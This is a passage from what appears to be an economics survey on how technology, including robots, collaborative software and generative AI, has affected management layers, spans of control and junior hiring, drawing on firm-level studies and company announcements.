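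A wide span could in principle have the opposite effect. If a chief executive spends 25 hours a week on direct reports, four managers would get more than six hours each, while seven would get about three and a half. With less time to check each manager's work, the chief executive might have to leave more decisions to the managers. Rajan and Wulf mention this argument, which comes from Aghion and Tirole's work on authority. The diaries suggest that chief executives at least partly made up for the lost time by spending more of their week inside the company.

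The diaries are limited evidence for where decisions were made. *Span of control and span of activity* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2012) matched them with organization charts for 65 companies. But the diaries didn't record what each meeting was for, according to *Span of Control and Span of Attention*, a 2014 Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article about the research. A chief executive who meets division heads every week might be making their decisions or only hearing about them. The evidence that decisions moved up comes mainly from the appointment of functional managers and its effect on pay.

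Klein goes further than Wulf and says the data don't support a general trend towards smaller and flatter firms. That is too strong for the top of large companies, where the number of intermediate positions did fall. He may well be right about the levels below the division heads, since nobody in this line of research counted the layers there.

If a company removes the manager between the chief executive and five division heads, the chief executive may take over that manager's decisions or give them to the division heads or a new head of marketing. The organization chart has two levels in all three cases.

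### Reorganization further down

Two studies from the early 2000s looked at ordinary workplaces instead of top teams. They examined whether technology and reorganization occur together, and both linked reorganization to skilled workers.

In "Skill-Biased Organizational Change?" (2001), Caroli and Van Reenen followed workplaces in Britain and France. They defined organizational change as removing layers of managers, giving workers more authority, and having them do a wider range of tasks. Workplaces that reorganized employed relatively fewer unskilled workers afterwards. Reorganization was less common in regions where skilled workers were becoming more expensive relative to unskilled ones. It raised productivity more in workplaces where the staff were already skilled.

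These results fit the theory quite well, because skilled workers need experts less. They suggest that the supply of skilled workers limits delayering, whatever technology a firm has, although the category also includes changes that don't affect the number of layers.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in "Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor" (2002), combined data on computers at several hundred large US companies in the late 1980s and early 1990s with a survey of how the companies organized work. The survey covered practices such as self-managing teams and letting workers decide how to do their jobs and how fast. Companies with more computers were more likely to use these practices and to employ more skilled people. Computers also contributed more to output in companies that had reorganized this way.

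This is stronger evidence that computers and reorganization are complements than that one causes the other. The study asked most companies about their organization only once, so it can't rule out that companies that already trusted their workers found more uses for computers. Rajan and Wulf cite it as an example of how hard it is to separate information technology from working practices. Like Bloom and colleagues' later survey of manufacturers, the study measured how much workers decided, not how many layers of management were above them.

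### What became of the 1958 forecast

The forecast was wrong about timing. The number of middle managers grew through the 1960s, and for most of the next 25 years researchers had little evidence that computers were reducing that number. This may be partly because companies used faster computers to collect more information, as Radner's model allows, and needed people to read it and act on it.

By the 1990s nearly all of the 1,000 largest US companies said they had downsized, and many people blamed computers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997), in *Middle Management Downsizing*, noted that this contradicted earlier research, which had found that computers increased the number of middle managers. They tried to explain the conflict using data on American city governments. Greater use of computers was associated with fewer middle managers where top officials controlled both the computers and the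 main decisions, and with more where departments controlled them. On this account, people who control computers use them to do what they already wanted to do, and middle managers seldom want to cut their own jobs.

Leavitt and Whisler came closer to predicting where decisions would be made. Administrative functions grew at the top of companies with more computers, which is roughly the recentralization they described, although it came later than they expected and chief executives shared the work with a larger team. Drucker's forecast that levels would fall by half was less accurate. The only levels that anyone tracked across many large companies fell by a quarter between 1986 and 1998, and that decline included the effect of competition. Nobody counted all the layers across many companies in 1988, so the exact error in his forecast cannot be known.

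More recent software may be having some of the effects that early forecasters expected. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* covers 3,017 listed companies between 2010 and 2019, some of which adopted tools that let teams plan and track their work together. In the years after adoption, the proportion of managers in a company's workforce fell by 3.2% compared with companies that hadn't adopted the tools. Job advertisements for non-managers also used 5–7% more words about working in decentralized settings. A company of constant size with 100 managers would end up with about 97, a reduction it could easily make without removing a layer.

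## Firms observed gaining and losing a layer

To see a layer disappear, researchers need records that place every employee in a layer and follow the same firms from year to year. French payroll records do both, and they cover many firms with only one or two layers. Caliendo and colleagues used them to follow between 72,000 and 78,000 manufacturers a year from 2002 to 2007. These firms produced about 90% of French manufacturing's value added, which is the value of what firms sell minus the cost of the materials and services they buy.

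Their four layers are workers, supervisors, senior staff and paid owners or directors. They counted a layer as present if anyone in it worked at least one hour during the year.

### Moving between one layer and two

The table shows how many layers firms had and what happened to them a year later. The researchers say that single-layer firms have about four people on average, and the sizes of firms with more layers are scaled up from that using total hours worked.

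| Layers | Share of observations | Average size (people) | One layer a year later | Two | Three | Four | No longer in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4 | 67.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 28% | 8 | 10.7% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 35% | 42 | 1.2% | 13.1% | 67.6% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 19% | 110 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 20.5% | 71.3% | 6.2% |

About one in nine two-layer firms had a single layer a year later, but firms also moved in the other direction. Over the whole period, firms moved from two layers to one 11,106 times and from one to two 10,177 times, or about eleven moves down for every ten up.

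Among firms that stayed in the data, 26% changed their number of layers in a given year, compared with 3.9% of the large listed US companies that Ewens and Giroud studied. Firm size probably explains part of the difference. In a firm of eight people, the upper layer may be one person, so one retirement can remove it.

Some of these changes may exist only in the payroll records, which leave out owners who run their firms without drawing a wage. A firm that appears to have one layer may therefore have an owner directing the workers, and a firm whose owner started taking profits instead of a wage would seem to have lost a layer. Only about two-thirds of the two-layer firms consist of workers and supervisors. The rest have some other pair of groups, such as workers and a paid owner.

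### Shrinking before losing a layer

Firms that dropped a layer had usually been shrinking. The researchers looked at firms that kept the same number of layers for three years and changed it in the fourth. In the two years before the change, firms that added a layer had grown faster than firms of similar size, and firms that dropped one had done worse. The more layers a firm added or dropped at once, the faster it had been growing or shrinking. Firms with more value added were less likely to drop a layer, however many they started with.

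The changes in the year of the move itself look like this:

| | Added a layer | No change | Dropped a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 13% | 74% | 14% |
| Total hours worked | +4.0% | −1.2% | −8.1% |
| Value added | +3.2% | −0.7% | −5.0% |

This fits the earlier point that a small firm may have too few questions to keep an expert busy. The estimates imply that in a typical firm that gained or lost its second layer, workers put in a little under five hours for every hour worked by the person above them. If that person spends all day answering five workers' questions, losing two of those workers frees two-fifths of the day for ordinary work, even though neither the technology nor anyone's knowledge has changed.

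### Pay in the layers that remain

Caliendo and colleagues test a theory in which a firm that drops its top layer needs the remaining people to know more. Knowledge is hard to observe, so they use hourly pay as a measure of it. The table gives the average change in pay, relative to the general trend, for each layer that existed both before and after the move.

| Change in layers | Workers | Supervisors | Senior staff |
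|---|---|---|---|
| From one to two | −12% | | |
| From two to one | +18% | | |
| From two to three | −5% | −23% | |
| From three to two | +6% | +28% | |
| From three to four | −2% | −6% | −18% |
| From four to three | +1% | +4% | +14% |

Every change has the sign the theory predicts. The largest changes are in the layer next to the one the firm adds or drops. This also fits the theory, since the knowledge of people in that layer overlaps most with that of the people above them.

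One of the researchers' examples is a firm that went from three layers to two as its value added fell by about 20%. It lost its top layer, ten workers and one supervisor. Average pay rose by 3% among the remaining workers and 13% among the remaining supervisors.

The reorganization seems to have changed few people's pay. Those who stayed in the same layer earned about the same as before, and average pay changed because different people moved in and out of each layer. When a firm added a layer, it promoted or let go of its best-paid workers and hired lower-paid ones. When it dropped a layer, the people who came into the remaining layers earned more than those who left.

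Workers' average pay could rise when a firm drops a layer simply because the firm starts calling its supervisor a worker, even if nobody's knowledge changes. To check for this, the researchers looked at the distribution of pay across the whole firm, which relabelling doesn't affect. Pay in the lower part of that distribution still rose, so relabelling can't be the whole explanation.

They also estimated that workers in firms that went from two layers to one had about 10% more years of experience afterwards, but only 0.5% more years of schooling. This suggests that firms replace a supervisor mostly with workers' practical knowledge. The estimates are weak evidence, though, because the payroll records don't include education or experience, so the researchers had to predict both from age, occupation and pay.

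The theory predicts headcount less well. It implies that a firm dropping a layer should cut its higher remaining layers proportionally more than its lower ones, but in most cases the researchers found the opposite. They suggest several possible reasons, including that skilled people may be harder to hire quickly and that the helping cost may change when a firm changes its number of layers.

### Whether technology removed any of these layers

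The French study can't show whether technology caused any firm to lose its second layer. It has no data on the technology firms used, and the researchers stress that they haven't identified the cause of any reorganization.

The rise in workers' pay doesn't show why the firm lost a layer. Better software or training may have let workers resolve more cases alone, so the firm no longer needed its supervisor. Or the supervisor may have left because the firm was shrinking, and the firm then needed more knowledgeable workers. Yearly data would show better-paid workers and one layer fewer in either case.

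Productivity doesn't show why firms dropped a layer either. The figures above imply that value added per hour rose by about 3% in firms that dropped a layer, compared with 0.5% in firms that made no change. A tool that made supervisors unnecessary would have this effect, but so would a firm cutting its overheads in a downturn before its sales had finished falling.

The method also tends to hide the effects of technology. The researchers subtract the general trend from their estimates, and argue that most improvements in computing and communication reach the whole economy at once and so are unlikely to explain the differences between firms. That is a good argument for their purposes, but if a technology had been removing layers throughout French manufacturing, its effect would be part of the trend they subtract.

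The average number of layers fell slightly, from 2.60 in 2002 to 2.51 in 2007, equivalent to one firm in eleven losing a layer. Firms also shrank, with average hours falling by about 13% over the same period. Their smaller size might explain the whole decline in layers, so even this trend is poor evidence that technology was responsible.

### Why some lawyers work without associates

Law offices are useful for studying the choice between one layer and two because their layers have names. Partners own the firm and bring in clients, and associates work under them. An office with partners but no associates has a single layer of lawyers.

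Garicano and Hubbard (2007), in *Managerial Leverage Is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, used confidential data on thousands of US law offices from the 1992 Census of Services. They found that larger markets for legal services with more specialized lawyers have a larger share of lawyers working in hierarchies and more associates per partner.

Their explanation starts with specialization. A small town may have too little tax work to occupy a tax lawyer, so each lawyer takes whatever cases come in and learns a little about many areas of law. In a large city, a lawyer can work on tax all year and learn it in depth. That knowledge is more valuable when it is applied to more cases, so the specialist hires associates to do the easier part of each one.

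The condition for a second layer given earlier, q > h × s, shows why depth matters. Suppose a new lawyer can solve 70% of incoming problems, and helping with a problem takes the partner half as long as handling it from the start. A generalist partner who can solve 80% would solve only a third of the problems an associate passed up, too few to justify the time, so the generalist does better working without associates. A specialist who can solve 95% would solve five-sixths of them and do better with a team of six or seven.

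Garicano and Hubbard also tested whether differences in the kind of demand between places, or simply firm size, could explain their results, and found evidence against both. But their data cover different offices in a single year, so they show where lawyers have a second layer but don't track any office as it gains or loses one.

A later study, *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, compared lawyers between 1977 and 1992. Inequality in their earnings increased substantially, and the ratios of partners to associates changed as expected if it had become easier for lawyers to work together. That agrees with the theory's prediction that easier communication favours hierarchy. It would also mean that the technology of the period strengthened the second layer in law offices, although the ratios alone can't show which technology was responsible, if any.

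In both industries, the size of the market or the firm largely explains which firms have a second layer. French workshops lose their supervisor when they have too little work, and small-town lawyers don't have enough work in one field to need an associate.

### Software that lets teams manage themselves

Other researchers have data on technology but not on layers. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, the study of listed companies mentioned above, uses job advertisements that asked for experience with Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen to identify companies that adopted one of these tools. The main analysis compares 622 adopters with 941 similar companies that didn't adopt a tool, before and after adoption. Managers made up about 25% of the workforce on average, so the 3.2% fall reported earlier is a drop of 0.8 percentage points.

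The researchers chose not to measure layers. They count only the top two of four levels of seniority as managers, which excludes first-line supervisors, the people who matter most for the choice between one layer and two. When they include the level below, the managers' share falls more, by 1.7 points.

After adoption, the number of managers grew by about 4% relative to similar companies, while the number of other employees grew by about 20%. More managers left than before, but the companies hired enough to replace them. Since the number of managers grew, these companies probably didn't remove a layer of management.

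The size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate takes the number of managers from online career profiles and the total number of employees from company accounts. When both come from the profiles, the fall is only 0.2 of a point and barely significant.

The researchers say they can't be confident that the tools caused the change, since companies chose whether to adopt them. Adopters advertised more IT jobs, mostly in the first year. A company that was expanding its software team might well buy Jira for it, and the company's proportion of managers would fall if software teams needed fewer managers. The researchers allow for other changes that often come with such tools, including cloud computing, and still find an effect.

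They expect two kinds of software to reduce the number of managers. One helps each manager supervise more people, and the other helps workers work without supervision. Only the second should give workers more say. They take the increase in advertisements for people who can work independently as a sign that these tools are the second kind.

Garicano's theory doesn't always lead to the same conclusion about the first kind. The researchers assume that workers will need as much supervision as before. In his model, workers learn less and ask more when managers can answer faster, so the firm may not need fewer managers.

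### Robots and managers in Canada

The effect of robots on managers seems to have been much larger. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon 2020), a paper from Canada's statistics agency, used customs records to identify firms that had bought robots. This works because Canada makes hardly any robots. The journal version is *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu 2021).

Dixon combined the customs records with tax data and with a survey of nearly 4,000 workplaces between 2001 and 2006. A workplace that doubled its stock of robots had about 5% fewer managers and up to 1% more other employees. Workplaces that went from no robots to some had about half as many managers in 2003 as in 2001, and they stayed near that level until 2006. In other workplaces the number of managers hardly changed.

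Dixon's main explanation is that robots do the same thing the same way every time, so managers have less to check. Factory managers spend much of their day monitoring workers' effort and the quality of what they make, which lends this explanation some support. Robots also led workplaces to employ fewer middle-skilled people, such as machinists and technicians, and more people with low or high skills. Low-skilled work is easier to measure, and highly skilled people may need less direction.

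The workplaces don't seem to have bought robots to save on managers. In the survey, investment in robots was associated with a greater emphasis on quality, and had no clear relationship with the importance of cutting labour costs. But workplaces may also have changed how they were run in other ways when they bought robots, and comparing adopters with similar workplaces can't rule that out.

Halving the number of managers could mean removing a layer or thinning one out. Dixon doesn't count layers or report how many workplaces ended up with no managers, but the evidence on spans of control suggests thinning. The survey asked managers how many people worked under them, including the people who reported to their subordinates. If a factory head lost an entire layer of supervisors, that number would fall slightly, because it would no longer include the supervisors. If half the supervisors left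 and the others took over their teams, it would rise for each supervisor who remained. Dixon found that it rose for managers who stayed in the same job, though only by about a quarter of a person for each doubling of the robot stock.

The remaining managers also made fewer decisions. In workplaces that adopted robots, non-managerial employees took over more of the decisions about training, and owners or head offices took over more of the decisions about production technology. A workplace can therefore keep its middle layer even as that layer has fewer people and makes fewer decisions.

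## What has happened to layers in firms that adopt AI

Hardly anyone has counted the layers in firms before and after they adopted AI. Ewens and Giroud have come closest, by combining their layer counts for listed US companies with data on which companies invested in AI. Other researchers have studied who works at adopting firms, how often customers ask for a manager, and how software developers divide their time. These studies don't count layers, but they cover more recent technology, and some have better evidence about causes.

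### Layers at companies that recruit AI specialists

Ewens and Giroud measure AI adoption by the share of a company's job advertisements that involve AI skills, since a company that builds its own AI systems needs to hire people who know how. They compare each company with itself in other years, adjusting for its size and for trends that affect every company.

Companies that advertised more AI jobs had slightly fewer layers. Each extra percentage point in the AI share of job advertisements goes with about 0.6% fewer layers. The typical company in this part of the study had 11 layers, so it would have 0.07 of a layer less. To lose a whole layer at that rate, it would have to raise the AI share by nearly 16 points, which few companies are likely to do unless they sell AI. (These figures assume that the researchers recorded the share as a fraction between 0 and 1. The effect would otherwise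 be implausibly large.)

The estimate is also imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% fewer layers per point to a tiny increase. Three other measures of adoption give similar results, but they add little because they come from the same kind of job advertisement data. The researchers say their tests lack statistical power because only 18% of companies changed their number of layers between 2016 and 2023.

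The same method gives a clearer result for a jump in demand. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, pharmaceutical companies' layers increased by about 3–4% relative to other companies, equivalent to two or three in ten companies each adding one layer. This agrees with the French evidence that growing firms add layers. Ewens and Giroud checked that pharmaceutical companies' layers hadn't already been increasing relative to other companies' before 2020.

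The analysis of AI has no such check on timing. A company might have begun to flatten before it advertised for AI specialists, or a new chief executive might have decided on both at once. Comparing each company with itself over time rules out permanent differences between companies as an explanation, but not these two possibilities. The result is a weak correlation in the direction most theories of hierarchy predict, which is far from enough to show that AI removed layers.

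Ewens and Giroud also find that the average listed company had fewer layers at the end of the period than at the start, even though three-quarters of the changes they saw within companies were increases. Most likely, the set of listed companies changed, for example because companies with few layers went public. If so, the falling average is weak evidence that individual companies flattened.

The data end in 2023, only about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The measure also misses companies that only bought chatbot subscriptions for their staff, because they did not need to hire specialists.

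### More junior staff and fewer managers before chatbots

In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied an earlier period, 2010 to 2018, mainly using résumés covering about 64% of full-time US workers. They identified AI specialists by searching for 67 terms, such as "recurrent neural network", that seldom appear in job advertisements except alongside machine learning and its main branches. They excluded technology companies to study firms that use AI rather than firms that invent it.

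One study sorted employees into three groups: junior employees, who manage nobody; team leads and middle managers; and senior employees, who run departments or the whole company. It then examined whether companies whose share of AI specialists grew faster also changed their mix of these groups.

If one company's share of AI specialists grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its share of junior employees rose by 1.6 percentage points more, and its middle and senior shares each fell by about 0.8 points more. The table shows what this means for a company with 1,000 employees and the average mix of junior, middle and senior staff.

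| | Without the extra AI investment | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior employees | 690 | 706 |
| Team leads and middle managers | 200 | 192 |
| Department heads and executives | 110 | 102 |
| Junior employees per manager | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The company has about 5% fewer managers, a cut it could easily make without removing a layer. The drop is still notable because AI-investing companies were growing, and growing companies usually add managers. Across all companies, the share of junior staff rose by only 0.18 points over the eight years.

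A company's mix of junior and senior staff in 2010 didn't predict how much it later invested in AI, so the result isn't simply due to flat companies investing more in AI. The estimates barely change after controlling for each company's size, finances, location and industry wages. But they compare changes in AI investment and staff mix over the same eight years, so they can't show which came first.

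The new junior employees were relatively well educated. In the companies that invested more in AI, the share of employees without a college education fell by about 7 percentage points, and the share with a master's degree rose by about 3. Some of the new junior staff were presumably the AI specialists themselves, since a data scientist who manages nobody counts as junior. The others may have needed less help because they were better educated, whether or not they used AI. Babina and colleagues think AI let employees at every level solve more problems themselves, as Garicano's theory predicts when answers become easier to get. That is plausible, but hiring better-educated people would produce the same figures.

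The AI of that period mostly made predictions, such as how much of a product customers would buy or which payments looked fraudulent, and couldn't write replies to customers. Babina and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in the published version of their paper, but their evidence still ends four years before ChatGPT's release.

### Fewer beginners since 2022

Research on generative AI has found the largest changes at the bottom of firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could affect. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

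| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |

Young people's employment in exposed occupations would have risen by 10% if it had kept pace with that of their peers. It is 19% below that level, and the gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

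Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and little of it from layoffs or resignations. A support firm with 120 agents, of whom 36 leave each year, could shrink to 102 in a year without laying anyone off by replacing only half of those who leave. The specialists above them might notice only that fewer new agents were joining. Customer service is one of the occupations in which employers have cut back on young workers. Employment among older customer service representatives has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research.

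Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly use AI to help with their own work. It also fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can write down. Where the work relies on tacit knowledge, experienced workers' employment grew faster. This fits the theory of knowledge hierarchies, which depends on experts' knowledge being tacit.

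Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim that AI caused the gap, and they list several reasons for caution. Exposed occupations were already following different trends around the time of the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Iscenko and Millet (2026) criticized an earlier version of the study and argued that AI isn't the most plausible explanation for the pattern. Other critics blame economic uncertainty, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, or offshoring.

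In reply, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. These findings answer the simplest rival explanations well. But the payroll data don't record which firms use AI, so the study can only compare occupations.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use job advertisements to identify firms that adopt AI. They searched nearly 200 million US advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and had a language model read the matches. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so. These adopters average 546 employees and account for 16% of the jobs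 in the data.

Junior employment followed the same trend at AI adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began falling at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had followed the trend at other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before. The average adopter had about 226 junior employees and 320 senior ones, so the 9% gap amounts to about 20 junior employees.

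The decline began suspiciously early, before many of these firms had advertised for anyone to bring in generative AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, they may start hiring juniors again. Alternatively, something else may have affected the same firms at the same time.

To deal with that possibility, the researchers compare juniors with seniors within the same firm and quarter, which removes any shock that affects both groups equally. They also allow for industry trends that affect the two groups differently. In the two years before their first advertisement for an AI role, adopters do not differ significantly from other firms. Junior employment begins to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and is 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence that AI matters than the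 comparison of occupations, though firms still chose when to adopt.

At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs. If AI had made juniors good enough to do seniors' work, senior tasks should have started to appear in those advertisements, but there was little sign of this. So AI seems to have replaced some of what juniors do without letting them replace seniors. That fits AI that does juniors' tasks better than AI that advises juniors.

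Neither study suggests that the fall in junior hiring is universal. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research from Denmark which found that early-career employment had declined, but that firms adopting AI had mostly reorganized tasks rather than cut staff.

### How firms can lose managers and beginners together

Babina and colleagues find more junior staff at firms that invest in AI, and Hosseini and Lichtinger find fewer. They disagree partly because they define "junior" differently.

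| | Babina and colleagues | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Junior | Junior |
| Experienced staff who manage nobody | Junior | Mostly senior |
| Managers | Middle or senior | Senior |

Suppose a firm of 100 people has 40 beginners, 30 experienced staff who manage nobody, and 30 managers, and these numbers then change to 35, 37 and 28. By Babina and colleagues' definition, the firm has gone from 70 junior employees to 72 and become flatter. By Hosseini and Lichtinger's definition, it has gone from 40 juniors to 35 and become more senior. Both descriptions are right, because the firm now has fewer beginners, fewer managers, and more experienced staff who manage nobody.

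A firm that continued in this direction would end up with a single layer of experienced people. But no study has followed the same firms through both changes, so it isn't clear that any real firm is doing this.

The technology also differs between the studies. A 2015 forecasting system gave employees better answers, so they had less reason to ask a manager. In that case, the theory predicts wider spans and possibly fewer layers of managers, while the people who do the work stay. A language model can write the reply or the code, which takes work from the bottom layer first. At least for a time, the firm may still need its experts but have fewer people below them. Some models of AI whose output needs checking predict this early narrowing of spans.

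Neither pattern amounts to removing a layer. At the average adopter in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, the number of juniors per senior employee falls from 0.71 to 0.64. This ratio shows how much of the bottom layer remains, but it isn't a span of control, because many of the seniors manage nobody.

Friebel and colleagues offer a reason to expect some of the decline to reverse. In their model, firms have a fixed number of tasks, seniors complete more tasks than juniors, and seniors can only come from juniors who have learned on the job. In the long run, firms need just enough juniors to replace the seniors who leave. If d is the share of seniors who leave each year, e the share of juniors who leave, and q the share of juniors who learn enough to become seniors, then

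juniors per senior = d / ((1 − e) × q).

Productivity doesn't appear in the formula. If AI makes everyone faster, firms end up smaller, but with the same number of juniors per senior as before.

Suppose 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and 5% of the juniors who stay learn enough to be promoted. A firm then needs 2.5 juniors for every senior to replace the seniors who leave. If a junior can do one task a day and a senior two, 40 seniors and 100 juniors can do 180 tasks a day. Now suppose AI makes everyone 50% faster.

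| | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| First year with AI | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Five years later | 32 | 57 | 1.8 |
| Long run | 27 | 67 | 2.5 |

At first only the number of juniors falls, because the seniors are already trained and keep their jobs. With only 40 juniors, the firm trains too few people to replace the seniors who leave, so it has to hire juniors again. After several years it has its old shape at about two-thirds of its old size. Friebel and colleagues show that if the initial change is large enough, firms can swing back and forth, as a shortage of seniors leads to a rush to hire juniors and later to a surplus of seniors.

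AI changes the ratio of juniors to seniors permanently only if it helps juniors learn faster. If 15% of juniors became good enough to be seniors each year, instead of 5%, the firm would need only 0.8 juniors per senior. Friebel and colleagues call this shape a diamond, as opposed to a pyramid.

In the model, seniors take tasks themselves and never answer a junior's question, so it can't show whether firms still need a layer of experts. It does show why a drop in junior hiring over three or four years is weak evidence that firms will permanently do without a bottom layer. Some executives have made the same point about training. Friebel and colleagues quote Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, calling the idea of replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard".

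### How often people ask for help

The theory's central quantity is the number of questions that reach an expert, and few researchers have measured it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) comes close, with data on 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm that gave agents an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies to customers' messages, and the agents decided whether to use them.

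With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Customers also became less likely to ask for a manager, according to the preprint of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study. The assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, where agents had less training and experience. The theory assigns rare problems to specialists, so helping agents solve them could reduce specialists' work, whereas help with common problems such as password resets would only save agents' time.

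Customers' requests for a manager are an imperfect measure of escalations. Some customers ask for a manager because they are angry, and the researchers found that customers were more polite when agents had the assistant. An agent may also consult a specialist without the customer knowing. Still, requests and escalations probably rise and fall together, since a customer whose problem is solved has little reason to ask for anyone else.

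Fewer escalations would allow wider spans, but would probably have little effect on layers at first. Suppose an AI assistant cut escalations by a quarter, from 24 a round to 18, in the support firm with 120 agents and six specialists. The firm would then need four and a half specialists and presumably employ five, so the layer would remain.

Agents seem to learn from the assistant as well as rely on it. When the software failed, agents who had used it for several months still worked faster than they had before they got it. Agents who tended to ignore its suggestions showed no such gain. In the theory's terms, the assistant raises z, the share of cases that workers can solve alone, partly by teaching them. Before it arrived, managers coached each agent in a short weekly session and could review only a few conversations. The assistant therefore took over part of the manager's teaching, though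 the study doesn't show whether managers spent less time coaching as a result.

The same evidence could support Friebel and colleagues' diamond. If agents learn in two months what used to take six, a firm needs fewer beginners in training at any time. But an agent who quickly becomes good isn't necessarily ready to be a specialist, and the small decline in the best agents' quality suggests people near that level had little to learn from the assistant.

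Software developers provide evidence on a different use of experts' time. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied developers on GitHub, a site where people write and share code. GitHub used an internal ranking to decide who got its programming assistant, Copilot, for free. Developers just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise similar, so a difference between them is probably due to Copilot.

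Hoffmann and colleagues observed 187,489 developers weekly from July 2022 to July 2024. According to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), developers with Copilot did 5.4 percentage points more coding and 10 points less project management. They worked with 79.3% fewer people and on about 15 more projects. Hoffmann and colleagues found larger effects among less able developers, and concluded that AI could flatten hierarchies in knowledge work.

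This is the best evidence that AI can reduce the need to consult other people. A developer who asks Copilot instead of a colleague doesn't take up the colleague's time. Less able developers have the most questions, so it makes sense that their work changed most.

The developers in the study managed projects themselves alongside their coding, and nobody in the study was a manager whose job could disappear, so the results are not direct evidence that AI reduces management layers. When the developers did less project management, some of the work may have become unnecessary, but some may have fallen to other people on the project or not got done. The review also describes a drawback of working alone. Developers with AI explored more projects individually, but the projects moved away from major new features and towards small improvements.

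In a company, a team leader who spends half the week coordinating developers might have less to do. But if the developers also write more code, somebody has to review it. Whether the team leader ends up with more or less work depends on which change is larger, and we can't tell that from the GitHub data.

### What companies have announced

Company announcements mix removing layers with widening spans and cutting costs. In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that each major part of the company should raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. Although Jassy said he wanted fewer layers, the target concerned spans. A unit with 100 managers and 1,000 other employees could meet it by turning 12 managers into individual contributors, without removing a layer.

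In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, mentioning both AI and a wish for fewer layers in its message to staff. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts weren't really driven by money or AI. He attributed them to culture, saying that Amazon had acquired too many people and layers as it grew. If he is right, the cuts are weak evidence of how AI affects hierarchies.

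Bayer, the German drug and chemicals company, is a clearer example of deliberate delayering, but AI wasn't the reason for it. Bill Anderson, who became chief executive in 2023, set out to remove management layers and let small teams make more of their own decisions. He presented this as a way to reduce bureaucracy, at a time when Bayer was heavily in debt and under pressure to cut costs. Because companies can try to remove layers without any new technology, a company removing them after buying AI is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

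Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, gave AI as the reason for its job cuts. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and said that AI tools and smaller, flatter teams had made a new way of working possible. But Block had more than doubled its staff between 2019 and 2023, so it may also have been undoing earlier hiring. Cutting a workforce by two-fifths would probably remove layers even without AI, since the French firms that dropped a layer had usually been shrinking beforehand.

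In the Gallup data described earlier, managers' average number of direct reports rose between 2024 and 2025. If firms had only stopped hiring beginners, that average would have fallen. Some employers must therefore have cut managers faster than the people below them, or given managers larger teams. But the data cover all kinds of employers, so to attribute the increase to AI, researchers would need to know which of the managers with very large teams work at firms that use it, and whether those teams grew before or after the firm started using it.
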